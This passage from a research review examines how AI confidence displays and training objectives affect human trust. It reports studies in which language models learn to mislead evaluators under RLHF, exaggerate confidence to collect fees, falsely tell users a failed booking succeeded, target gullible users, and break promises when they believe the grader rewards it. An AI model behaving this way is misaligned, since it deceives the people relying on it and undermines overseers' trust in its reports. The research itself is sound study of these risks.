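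They also tested a simpler policy that used only a classifier's uncertainty, showing advice where the classifier was least sure. On emails, accuracy fell steadily as this policy showed more advice. The uncertainty measured how hard an email was, not how much the advice would help. This is the closest any of these studies comes to comparing a rule based on the estimate alone with one that uses the details of the case. But the simpler policy had to show as much advice as it was allowed to, and the comparison didn't include the opposite rule of showing advice only when the classifier was confident.

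The email result seems to conflict with the finding that an aid should show every estimate. One likely reason is that the email program gave only a verdict, while the people checking statements could also see how confident the AI was. Hiding bad advice may help partly because it makes up for a missing confidence figure.

In a new experiment, 545 people judged 20 emails or images each. Either the policy decided when they saw advice, or they could ask for it a limited number of times. On images, people were right 80% of the time under the policy and 77% when they chose for themselves. On emails, the figures were 82% and 83%, which is not a significant difference. People followed the email advice 96% of the time when they had asked for it and 85% of the time when the policy showed it. People who ask for advice may already be more willing to take it, so this doesn't prove that people resist advice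 they didn't request. Under the policy, accuracy on emails would have been 85% if everyone had followed the advice they saw.

People can learn something from which information the aid shows. Someone who knows how the email policy works could infer from a missing verdict that the estimated benefit of showing it was small. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making* (Guo and Spiess, 2026) studies this problem for algorithms that pick out a few facts about each case. A sophisticated reader considers why the algorithm picked those facts, while a naive reader takes them at face value. A selection that is ideal for sophisticated readers can be arbitrarily bad for naive ones, so a designer has to know which kind of reader to expect.

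In a simulation with data on about 1,500 homes, choosing up to ten facts separately for each home cut readers' errors by more than half compared with a fixed selection. It also beat showing all 43 available facts, since extra facts can mislead a reader who combines them imperfectly. Guo and Spiess assume that the designer and the reader want the same thing. They note that a designer with other aims could deceive the reader by leaving out the most relevant facts while showing only true ones.

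### Targeting and publication

A designer can publish a display map in a line or a short table, and anyone with a record of past displays and outcomes can check how far off the figures are. Such a record may not reveal a case-dependent rule. In the insurance example, the random rule and the targeted rule both show 70% for 50 patients and 60% for the other 50, and treatment helps 30 patients in each group. The two records look identical unless someone sorts the patients by insurer, which would show that the targeted rule's display is correct for the unprofitable patients and ten points too high for the profitable ones.

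A rule can depend on the case and still be published. The manufacturer could announce that it adds ten points when the insurer pays full price, and a doctor who knew the patient's insurer could subtract them. Selective disclosure is harder to publish. Its principle can be stated in a sentence, but applying it requires trained networks that predict people's mistakes. Li and Yin's explanations have no short description, because each one is the result of a separate search. To reproduce one, a reader would need the behaviour model, the search procedure and the target, and she still couldn't do the calculation in her head.

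A display map can also harm one group more than another if the groups tend to have different estimates, but it cannot single out a person for any reason other than the estimate. A designer removes that protection by letting the display depend on other facts about the case, such as who is paying, whether the rule is learned in training or written by hand.

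## What the system is rewarded for

The drug manufacturer showed doctors inflated figures because it earned money from each treatment. A hospital that wanted patients to get the right treatment could have used the same kind of case-by-case rule to help its doctors. A display's effect on people depends heavily on its objective, the score that the designer or the training procedure tries to raise. That score can depend on whether readers end up with accurate beliefs, make correct decisions, approve of the aid, or use it and pay for it.

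### One estimate, four displays

A hypothetical example shows how these objectives can conflict. An aid names the city in a photograph, and its calibrated estimate of the chance that it is right is 55%. The reader treats probabilities as closer to 50% than they are, with γ = 0.6 as before. If the screen shows less than 50%, she ignores the aid, studies the photograph carefully and is right 65% of the time. If it shows 80% or more, she accepts the answer without looking at the photograph and is right 55% of the time. For values in between, she glances at the photograph, sometimes follows the aid and is right 60% of the time. She rates the aid as soon as she sees its answer and gives confident answers higher ratings. The aid's owner earns a fee for each answer she accepts without looking.

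| Objective | Best display | What she then believes | How often she is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate beliefs | 58% | 55% | 60% |
| Correct decisions | Anything below 50% | Less than 50% | 65% |
| Approval | 100% | 100% | 55% |
| Being used | 80% or more | 70% or more | 55% |

The first two objectives both benefit the reader, but they conflict because she undervalues her own careful look. If she compared the aid's 55% with her own 65% and acted on the comparison, an accurate belief would also lead to the best decision. Since she doesn't, a designer who cares only about her decisions has a reason to make her think the aid is worse than it is, which is belief management even though it helps her.

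Linguistic calibration rewards accurate beliefs, and LACIE's ranking comes closer to rewarding correct decisions. The other two objectives, ratings and purchases, are easier to measure because a company can count them without knowing which answers were right.

### Approval

Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People judge a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and training then raises the predicted score. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) was an early demonstration of how this could go wrong.

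In one task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote a program to solve a problem. It was rewarded for programs that passed the two simplest tests available, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

For the question task, 35 experienced readers evaluated the answers, with access to the passage and three minutes per question. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. They judged outputs on 250 questions per task, without knowing whether each output came from before or after the training.

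| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Share of verdicts that were wrong | Share of wrong outputs judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions; judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions; general preferences between chatbots | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs; two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

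The models' actual correctness barely improved. The trained models invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the evaluators' tests.

Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness and had people judge 160 of the questions. The models became correct more often, and people's acceptance of wrong outputs increased much less than after training on approval. The models' arguments on the question task were generally unconvincing because the training had not rewarded them, and evaluators often answered that they were unsure.

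Later work has weakened the result for the question task. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, examined the code and found that the software had cut the passages so short during training that about 86 to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The model that supplied the reward was not given the passage, so it couldn't tell a correct argument from a plausible one, and training could reward little except plausibility.

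Chandna and colleagues then restored the full passages in the setup based on general chatbot preferences and switched to a newer language model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. With the newer model but truncated passages, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it didn't fall as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human evaluation, and they ran only small checks on the programming task, where the software had cut off roughly a third of the problems. They still accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

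A forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from the original researchers. They say they withheld the passage to imitate people who have no time to check a long text, and they defend the cuts as common practice. On that reading, the experiment is reasonable evidence about judges who can't check an answer, but poor evidence about those who can. Users of a decision aid often can't check its answers, since they would need the aid less if they easily could.

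The effect of training on ratings also depends on when people give them. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained shopping assistants on ratings from simulated customers. A customer's true benefit was positive if the product she bought had the feature she needed, −1 if it didn't, and zero if she bought nothing. When customers rated the assistant straight after the conversation, training raised the ratings, but the true benefit fell below zero. One assistant told a customer who wanted an 8K television that two of the options had 8K resolution, when none did. When customers saw a simulated outcome of their purchase before rating the assistant, both ratings and true benefit rose. Asking for ratings only after the outcome is known would similarly move a decision aid's objective from approval towards correct decisions.

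### The Confidence Game

Arghal and colleagues use the Confidence Game, the model introduced earlier, to study what happens when an agent is rewarded for being used. A user has a series of tasks. She can do each one herself, which takes effort but always works, or pay the agent a fee that is worth less to her than that effort, though the agent may fail. The agent collects its fee whether or not it succeeds.

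The agent knows whether its chance of success on a task is high or low, and it reports one or the other. Honest agents always report the truth, while strategic agents report whatever brings in the most fees. Agents also differ in ability, and more capable agents have a high chance of success on more tasks. The user doesn't know whether her agent is honest or how capable it is. She updates her opinion of both after each round, but she sees whether the agent succeeds only if she delegates the task.

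If the user believes that the chance of success is p, delegating is worth it when

p > 1 − (effort − fee) / value of success

In the experiments, a success is worth 1. The user can do the task herself, which takes effort worth 0.50, or delegate it to the agent for a fee of 0.10, so she delegates when she thinks the agent's chance of success is above 60%. The agent's chance of success is 85% on an easy task and 15% on a hard one.

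In an equilibrium, neither side could do better by changing only its own strategy. Honest reporting can't be an equilibrium because a user who expected it would attribute an exaggerating agent's failures to bad luck. Exaggerating would even make the agent look more capable, since a report of high confidence suggests an easy task and more capable agents have more easy tasks.

The full analysis covers two rounds. In the second, a strategic agent has no future reputation to protect, so it reports high confidence on every task if the user will believe it. In the first, it weighs the current fee against the next one. An agent whose reputation would survive a failure exaggerates on every hard task. An agent that would lose the user's trust after one failure gains a fee now but has an 85% chance of losing the next one. If δ is the weight on the current fee and 1 − δ the weight on the next, exaggerating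 every time is worthwhile when δ > 0.85 × (1 − δ), or when δ is above about 0.46. Below that, the agent exaggerates on only some of the hard tasks. It can't stop completely, because the user would then go back to treating failures as bad luck.

Under-reporting, in which the agent reports low confidence on an easy task, benefits the agent only if the user treats a low report as at least as good a sign of an easy task as a high one. Honest agents report high confidence on every easy task, so she can interpret reports this way only if she believes that honest agents are in the minority. No change in the fee or the effort can remove that condition. Even when it holds, strategic agents that under-report on easy tasks also exaggerate their confidence on some hard ones. The theorem proves that such equilibria exist for a range of values, but not that they are common.

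### A language model in the agent's place

Arghal and colleagues then gave the agent's role to gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight language model from OpenAI. The prompt stated the model's true chance of success, so poor self-knowledge could not explain any gap between that chance and the confidence it reported. They varied the user's initial trust and the weight on the current fee across 100 combinations and collected 3,999 valid reports. The model reported high confidence on 98.3% of the easy tasks and on 56.0% of the hard ones, which it had only a 15% chance of completing.

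The prompt also told the model that it was a strategic agent, that a strategic agent's signal need not match the truth, and that it should maximize its payoff. The result is therefore evidence of how the model handles an explicit incentive, but it doesn't establish that the model would look for one on its own. The share of hard tasks on which the model exaggerated also varied with the prompt's wording, from 56% to 86% across five versions.

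The model exaggerated less than it should have under the theory. In cases where the only equilibrium was to exaggerate every time, it did so 71.6% of the time. It gave an average estimate of 68% for the chance that the user would delegate after a high report, in cases where she was certain to. When its next fee was guaranteed, its estimate was less than half of that fee. Its reports were usually the most profitable ones given these estimates, so much of its restraint seems to come from underestimating how far the user would trust it. A model that predicted her behavior more accurately would probably exaggerate more.

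In a second experiment, the model had to judge how likely it was to answer multiple-choice mathematics questions correctly. It answered each question once without the game and once as a strategic agent in the game.

| | No game | In the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 82.2% | 85.8% |
| Accuracy | 72.6% | 66.5% |
| Average confidence when right minus when wrong | 28.5 points | 13.9 points |
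| Accuracy of answers given at least 90% confidence | 86.8% | 74.0% |

The gap between confidence and accuracy doubled, from 9.6 to 19.2 points. More than half of this increase came from the drop in accuracy, which Arghal and colleagues could not explain. The change in the third row is worse for a user, because the model's confidence became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones.

### What the exaggeration costs the user

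In the first experiment, the user ends up with 0.50 if she does a task herself. If she delegates, she averages 0.75 on an easy task and 0.05 on a hard one. An honest report that leads her to delegate an easy task therefore leaves her 0.25 better off, while an exaggerated report that leads her to delegate a hard one leaves her 0.45 worse off. She needs the gains from nearly two easy tasks to offset that loss.

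Arghal and colleagues use these payoffs and the model's measured behaviour to calculate that a user who takes reports at face value loses 68% of what she would have gained by delegating to honest agents. The figure is an average over populations in which 10% to 90% of agents are honest, and the strategic agents cause all of the loss. It covers two rounds, but the researchers measured behaviour only in the first. About two-thirds of the loss comes from the second, where they assumed that strategic agents always exaggerate. In the first round, the measured behaviour would eliminate a little under half of the gains.

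Even a user who fully understands the agent can recover only about 29% of the loss, mainly by refusing to delegate when too many of the high reports are likely to be false. She can't recover the other 71% because the exaggeration, like the rounding described earlier, gives easy and hard tasks the same label, and knowing about the exaggeration doesn't help her tell them apart.

How the trusting user fares depends heavily on whether strategic agents are able. If every agent were strategic and able, the trusting user would lose 36% of the potential gains. If every agent were strategic and unable, she would lose 562% of them, which leaves her far worse off than if she had never used an agent. She breaks even when about 64% of the strategic agents are able.

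### The same objective in a hand-set map

A designer who collected the agent's fee could get the same effect from a display map. The simplest choice is to show 85% for every task. Using the same payoffs, the user's average result per task would be:

| | Aid that finds 80% of tasks easy | Aid that finds 20% of tasks easy |
|---|---|---|
| She does everything herself | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The aid shows its true estimates | 0.70 | 0.55 |
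| The aid always shows 85%, and she believes it | 0.61 | 0.19 |

This map involves no learning, and the designer needs to know only that she delegates when she sees more than 60%. With the better aid, she would keep delegating even if she discovered the map, because delegating would still give her 0.61 per task rather than 0.50, and she can't tell which tasks are hard. The map also harms her more than the language model did, since the model's measured behaviour would leave her with about 0.65 per task with the same aid.

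The equilibrium strategies come from algebra, as does the manufacturer's best display in *Persuasive Calibration*, so a designer could write them directly into software. A reward for being used can therefore distort the confidence a system displays, even without any training.

### What learning adds to a bad objective

Training can produce tricks that nobody thought of, which a hand-set map can't. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a chatbot trained on simulated users' ratings. In one task, it tried to book a ticket, but the booking system returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users gave poor ratings when the chatbot mentioned the error, so it learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded, expressing confidence in a false claim. Sometimes it tried to talk them out of the trip instead.

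Training can also teach a system to treat people differently depending on how easily they are misled, which a display map can't do. In another task, users described a temptation such as drug use, and a short background text hinted at whether each user was independent or gullible. Gullible users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them to give in. Even when they made up only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. An auditor who looked at average behaviour could easily miss this.

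Williams and colleagues tried adding safety examples to the training data and using another model to filter out harmful conversations. Neither method worked reliably, and the filter sometimes led to subtler manipulation. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, the manipulative chatbots often scored no worse than before training.

The side effects vary greatly in size. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small language models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. Across two models, two training methods and five kinds of harmful content, the rate of harmful content rose in 18 of 20 comparisons, although the models were instructed to stay truthful. Many of the rates started low. In sales pitches, one model's misrepresentation rose from 2.28% to 2.60%, a relative increase of 14% but only about one extra pitch in 300. Disinformation in social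 media posts nearly tripled for one model, from 1.66% to 4.79%, but fell for the other. These results support the claim that a commercial reward can lead to deception nobody asked for, but not a general estimate of how much.

### Whether a good objective is enough

Rewarding accurate beliefs or correct decisions removes the direct incentive to mislead. That may be enough to keep a fitted map from misleading users, if its model of how people respond is accurate. A learned policy is less predictable, because different policies can earn the same reward in training and behave differently afterwards.

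*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies one version of this problem. A model trained by reinforcement learning might learn to do what its developers intended, or it might learn to do whatever it believes will earn reward from the grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, the two kinds of model act alike, so training can't favour one over the other.

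To tell them apart, the researchers changed what a model believed about the grader. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader preferred one thing and the company's leadership preferred the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. The documents had to include leadership's opposing preference because a model trained only on the grader's preference might attribute it to everyone else too. If each copy then behaves the way its own grader supposedly prefers, the model is following the grader.

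They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish the job.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing the task | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
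|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version had broken its promise about as often before it saw any documents, so its behaviour changed because it believed the grader valued honesty. A second task, in which the model could falsify reports, showed a similar pattern. On harmless matters of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, the models also followed the grader's preferences more often as training progressed, averaged across 14 sets of tasks. Their choices between users, leadership and European law changed much less.

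Højmark and colleagues tested the method on models they had trained to please the grader, users or leadership. It mostly identified the right party, which gives it some support, but it had trouble with the model trained to please users. The o3 results also come from a single training run, and the growth in coding style was weak or uncertain on some tasks.

None of these experiments involved a confidence display, but the same reasoning applies. If training rewards a confidence-shaping policy when readers' beliefs are accurate, the policy might learn to inform readers, or it might learn to produce whatever the grader scores highly. The two policies would behave the same until they had reason to believe that the grader rewarded something else or was no longer present. A better objective makes harmful displays less likely, but good training scores can't show which policy the designer has. To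 help tell them apart, the designer could use the contrastive test, giving two copies of the policy opposite beliefs about whether the grader rewards accuracy or sales and comparing the confidence they display for the same cases.

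## What happens when people learn the display and designers refit it

How well a display works depends on how people respond to it, and their responses change with experience. Vodrahalli and colleagues fitted their map to responses from people who never found out which of the AI's answers were right. Users of real decision aids often do find out, as when a bank sees which customers default or someone who checked a forecast sees whether it rained.

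### Learning to read a display from feedback

Li and Steyvers tested how well people can learn what an AI's confidence means. In each of 50 trials, participants watched coloured dots move for one second, then saw which colour the AI said had the most dots and its confidence in that answer, from 0 to 100%. They judged whether the AI was right and immediately found out. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so the AI's confidence was the only useful clue. The researchers randomly assigned 200 people to four displays, and the AI was right half the time with each.

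| Display | Typical confidence when the AI was right | Typical confidence when it was wrong | People's accuracy in trials 1–10 | People's accuracy in trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

The overconfident display is the standard one with 1 added to the log-odds, so a designer could produce it with a display map. It misled people at first, and they accepted 62% of the AI's wrong answers. By the last ten trials they accepted only 19% and were as accurate as people who saw the standard display.

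The reversed display was much harder. Over the last 20 trials, 44% of the people who saw it were still right at most 60% of the time, compared with fewer than 15% for each of the other displays. All the displays contained the same amount of information, so an ideal reader could have scored 97% with any of them.

Li and Steyvers explain the learning with the two numbers introduced earlier, a reader's general readiness to trust the aid (b) and her sensitivity to the displayed figure (w). She sees a confidence c and perceives a probability v that the AI is right. She then learns the outcome g, which is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, and adjusts both numbers in proportion to her error:

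new b = b + r₁ × (g − v)

new w = w + r₂ × (g − v) × log-odds(c)

This is a version of the Rescorla–Wagner rule, which psychologists first used to describe conditioning. The learning rates r₁ and r₂ vary between people and depend on whether the AI was right.

Suppose a reader of the overconfident display has b = 0.62 and w = 0.6, close to that group's starting averages, and sees an answer with 70% confidence. She reads this as a 76% chance that the answer is right. If the answer is wrong, her error is −0.76. With the group's average learning rates after a wrong answer, 0.46 for b and 0.05 for w, b falls to 0.27 and w to 0.57. The next time she sees 70%, she will read it as 68%.

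By the end, the average b had fallen to −1.9 with the overconfident display and risen to 2.5 with the underconfident one. The average w rose from around 0.5 to nearly 3 with all three displays that kept the usual order. Almost every answer shown at 70% was right, so even the standard figures were too cautious, and people learned to treat small differences between figures as important.

With the reversed display, people who learned the pattern ended with a w of about −2.2, so they read high confidence as a bad sign. The rest ended near zero, so they ignored the confidence. In the model, the groups differ because the successful learners adjusted w about 30 times as fast as the rest when the AI was wrong. The researchers estimated these learning rates from the same behaviour, so the rates describe the difference better than they explain it.

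The experiment made learning unusually easy. Feedback was immediate, the confidence separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly, and participants had no opinion of their own to weigh against the AI's. A milder exaggeration would take longer to notice. If answers shown at 80% confidence are right 70% of the time, a person needs to see the outcomes of about 80 such answers before the gap is twice the likely random error.

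### Why the correction fades

If a map keeps estimates in order and stays the same, people who get feedback learn to convert the displayed figures back to the original estimates. The fitted map with α = β = 1 shows a 70% estimate as 86%. Someone who takes figures at face value will believe 86% at first. As she sees outcomes, her b falls towards −1, and she comes to read 86% as 70%. If the designer exaggerated because she ignores advice that she thinks is only 70% reliable, she will start ignoring it again.

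A map that corrects a misreading stays useful for longer, but its advantage also disappears eventually. For the reader with b = 0.60 and w = 0.69, the inverting map displays 43% to convey 60%. Her beliefs are accurate from the first day, so feedback reveals no consistent error for her to correct. But if the aid had shown her its estimates unchanged, feedback would have moved her towards b = 0 and w = 1, and she would eventually have read those correctly too. The map therefore lets her read the aid correctly sooner, which matters most where outcomes arrive late or never. It also leaves her unprepared for aids that display their real estimates.

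Exaggerated confidence can keep people's trust in an AI low even after they have relearned the scale. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) had people bet up to 10 cents on whether an AI's answers to 60 invented questions were right. After the tenth question, some people saw five wrong answers shown with high confidence. In the last 20 questions, they judged the AI correctly 90% of the time, compared with 92% for people who had not seen those errors. But they bet only 5.3 cents on average, compared with 6.8.

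Right answers shown with low confidence did slightly less harm than wrong answers shown with high confidence. People won about 5.2 cents per question without any such episode, 4.2 after five underconfident right answers and 4.0 after five confident wrong ones. Five confident errors in a row is an extreme case. A map that exaggerates confidence would spread such errors out, but it would also make them more common, and withdrawing the map might not restore the trust people had lost. Dhuliawala and colleagues see no contradiction with the 2022 result, because that study did not follow people over time.

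### Telling people about the miscalibration

An explanation from the designer should be quicker than learning from mistakes. Li and colleagues tested such an explanation in their study of city photographs, later retitled *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust*. The AI was right 70% of the time, and its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%. In the first experiment, 126 people got no help. In the second, another 126 read a statement that the AI was unconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, then practised on ten photographs with feedback. Both groups then judged 30 photographs without feedback.

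| | Overconfident AI, no help | Overconfident AI, help | Underconfident AI, no help | Underconfident AI, help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who recognized the miscalibration | 26% | 74% | 29% | 76% |
| Misuse (accepting wrong advice) | 41% | 32% | 30% | 32% |
| Disuse (rejecting right advice) | 73% | 80% | 83% | 80% |
| Gain in accuracy from the AI | 7.2 points | 8.0 points | 6.5 points | 7.0 points |

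With help, people accepted less of the overconfident AI's wrong advice but rejected more of its correct advice, so their accuracy hardly changed. People with the well-calibrated AI gained about 12 points in both experiments. The help also lowered people's trust in the accuracy of both miscalibrated AIs, although all three AIs were equally accurate.

The statement's wording may have contributed. People learned from it which way the AI's confidence was wrong but not by how much. Its example of overconfidence was an AI that shows 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, a gap of 20 points when the real gap was ten. Anyone who corrected by 20 points would have trusted the overconfident AI too little. But the statement about the underconfident AI also used a 20-point gap, and correcting by that much should have led people to accept far more of its advice, which they did not do. A general loss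 of trust fits both results better than overcorrection does.

This experiment is weak evidence against publishing a display map, because none of the participants saw one. With the map, they could have corrected each figure exactly and would have had less reason to doubt the AI's answers. The experiment does show that a warning such as "this AI is overconfident" is a poor substitute for the map.

### What makes a display easy to learn

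How quickly a person can learn to use an aid also depends on how its confidence relates to their own. In *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026) call the two aligned if the chance of a positive outcome never falls as either the person's or the AI's confidence in that outcome rises. The invented treatment example broke this condition because, among patients the doctor doubted would benefit, higher AI confidence went with a lower chance of benefit.

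Without alignment, a doctor has to learn the right decision separately for every combination of her own confidence and the aid's. If she has four levels of confidence and the aid has ten, there are 40 combinations. With alignment, she needs to learn only four cut-offs on the aid's confidence, one for each level of her own.

The theorems express this as regret, the total benefit she loses over T decisions by not yet knowing the best policy. If H is the number of levels of her confidence and B the number of levels of the aid's, then the worst-case regret grows at least as fast as

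√(H × B × T)

without alignment, whatever method she uses to learn. With alignment, a simple method keeps it within a constant multiple of

√(H × T × log T)

With alignment, the formula no longer includes the number of AI confidence levels. Ignoring constants and the logarithm, a doctor who sees ten levels could need about ten times as many cases to get equally close to the best policy if the levels are not aligned.

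Corvelo Benz and colleagues then ran learning algorithms on records of 703 people who played a card game with an AI's help and 471 who did the four tasks from Vodrahalli and colleagues' dataset. The algorithms that looked for cut-offs learned faster than one that treated every combination separately, except in the census task. Alignment was imperfect in these records, so the advantage does not require perfect alignment. People may learn differently from these algorithms, though.

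A map that keeps estimates in order moves the cut-offs but adds none, so by this account it should be about as easy to learn as the estimates themselves. The reversed display also needs only one cut-off, but a person who assumes that higher confidence is better will look for the acceptable answers on the wrong side of it. This plausibly describes the 44% who failed. A rule that depends on the case can be harder still to learn, because the same figure may mean different things for different patients. The theory assumes that the aid and its degree of alignment stay fixed, so it does not cover a designer who responds to what people have learned.

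### Refitting the map

Suppose a designer wants a reader to believe 80% whenever the estimate is 70%, because the reader ignores anything lower than 80%. The reader takes figures at face value at first, so the map displays 80%. After enough feedback, she reads 80% as 70%. The designer collects new data, sees that the map has stopped working and fits another, which displays 87%. The reader learns that one too. The third map displays 92%, the fourth 95%, and the ninth 100% after rounding. By then every estimate above 70% also appears as 100%, so the reader can't learn to tell them apart from the display.

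Refitting escalates like this when the designer wants the user to hold a belief that outcomes keep contradicting, even if the designer wants it for the user's own good. Refitting for accurate beliefs doesn't escalate, because once the user reads the figures correctly, new data give the designer no reason to change them.

Each of the nine maps is a fixed function that does not adapt to users. But the designer fits each new map using records of how people responded to the previous one, so the process as a whole is a learner.

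The old display may also change people in other ways before they provide new data. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) had 270 people predict strangers' incomes in three stages of 40 questions. They worked alone, then with an AI whose average confidence was 80%, then alone again. In the second stage, people's confidence in their own answers moved closer to the AI's, and some of the shift remained in the third. Their accuracy did not change significantly. When people received immediate feedback, the effect was weaker, and the third stage no longer differed significantly from the first.

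Every participant worked with the AI in the second stage, so practice may explain part of the shift. If the effect is real, it complicates refitting, because a person's own confidence strongly affects whether she takes advice. A designer who makes the aid display high confidence could make people surer of themselves, find that they ignore the aid more often, and conclude that the display should show even higher confidence.

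Lin and Chen (2024), in *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent*, work out when a designer can gain by changing the display faster than people can learn it. They compare the designer's average payoff with the best one fixed rule could give if the person fully understood it. A designer can get close to that benchmark by never changing the rule, as long as the person eventually does about as well as if she had known the best response to each display all along.

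Changing the display rule over time can sometimes gain the designer more than a fixed rule would if the user simply picks whatever has worked best on average so far. The designer gains almost nothing extra if the user learns well enough that no consistent substitution would have helped her, such as rejecting every time she had accepted at a displayed 80%. This theorem assumes that the user has no private information. In some related games, the other side can exploit even such a careful learner when she has private information. Users of a decision aid usually have their own view of the case, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that they are protected from exploitation.

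### An outer loop can reward changing people

Instead of fitting a new map to data, a company can run an A/B test, in which it shows users different versions at random and keeps the one with the best score. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied how such selection can change a system's behaviour when the score stays the same.

An incentive is present if some behaviour would raise a learner's score. It is hidden if the learner would not pick up that behaviour even with unlimited training, and revealed if it would. For example, a news recommender has an incentive to make its readers more predictable, because it would then predict their clicks better. If it is trained only to predict the current click, the incentive stays hidden.

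Krueger and colleagues built very simple tasks, which they call unit tests, to find out when such an incentive is revealed. In one of them, an agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect, and its reward depends on its current choice and its previous one:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the agent's reward by half a point now and raises it by a full point in the next round. An agent that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −0.5. The training uses only the current reward, so the agent should learn to defect, and with ordinary training it nearly always did.

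The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training. It trains many agents in parallel, and at regular intervals it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. An agent that cooperates is likely to have cooperated in the previous round too, so it tends to have a higher reward when the agents are compared. The outer loop copies it, and cooperation spreads. With large populations, the agents often ended up cooperating more than they defected, although neither the reward nor the inner training rule had changed. Larger populations and shorter intervals made this more likely.

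A second test, on prediction, gave the same result. The program had to predict two random numbers that averaged zero, so its best guess was zero for both. But if it guessed more than 0.5 for one, the other became perfectly predictable in the next round. The program learned this trick with the outer loop but not with ordinary training.

A standard method called Q-learning can reveal the incentive without an outer loop. It was also set to value only the current reward, yet it cooperated 80 to 90% of the time in three of five runs. Its current choice usually matched its previous one, so it credited current cooperation with rewards that earlier cooperation had produced.

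Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service in which showing an article increases a reader's interest in similar ones, and readers who dislike what they see use the service less. The outer loop made the recommender more accurate sooner, but it also changed readers' interests more and shifted the mix of readers faster. The simulation assumes that recommendations change people, so it is evidence about the training method, not about real readers.

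Their remedy, context swapping, rotates the agents through separate copies of the environment, so when one agent cooperates, the next to arrive gets the benefit. This reduced cooperation in the unit tests to nearly the level of ordinary training, with some exceptions for small populations and very short intervals. It did not work well in the news simulation.

### What carries over to confidence displays

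Suppose a company gives each of 20 groups of users a different display map for a month, and users rarely find out which answers were right. The company scores each map by how often people follow the aid in the last week, then replaces the worst maps with slightly altered copies of the best. A map that always shows 95% might get people out of the habit of checking, so that by the last week they would follow almost all of the aid's advice. The company would then keep that map because it had discouraged checking, even if nobody there had thought of that strategy.

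Vodrahalli and colleagues' optimizer could not have found the incentive to change people's habits, because their records covered only a person's immediate reaction to each piece of advice. A month-long A/B test measures those habits, so it can reveal the incentive.

The change isn't necessarily harmful. If the company scored maps by whether people's decisions were right, the same test could select a display that people quickly learn to read. Krueger and colleagues also stress that a system's effects on its own users can be desirable.

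The equivalent of context swapping would be to move each group of users to a different map every day. No map would then gain much from the habits it had created, but the meaning of 80% would change every day, so users could never learn it. Scoring each map only on people who have not seen it before would avoid this problem, but it would ignore every long-term effect, including good ones.

The unit tests probably overstate the danger for a simple map. Their selection was frequent, and their tasks contained only one trick to find. A designer who compares two maps every few months selects far more weakly, and a map with two parameters offers few tricks to find.

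### How fast and how finely each loop responds

Companies already select whole language models by A/B test. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter people and endorse their doubts and impulses. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like it. The company finished the release on a Friday, saw the problem by Sunday and began to withdraw the update on Monday.

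Selection was only part of the cause. The update also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training reward, which OpenAI believes made the model more agreeable. The A/B test missed the problem because it also measured whether users were pleased.

OpenAI had released five major updates of this kind in about a year, or about one every ten weeks. Automatic retraining can be much faster. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes a system that suggests edits to programmers as they type. The system receives more than 400 million requests a day, and Cursor, the company that runs it, needs only 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next.

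The system doesn't display a confidence figure, but it does learn when to show a suggestion. In a simplified version of its reward, a suggestion earns 0.75 if the programmer accepts it and −0.25 if she rejects it, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing a suggestion earns on average

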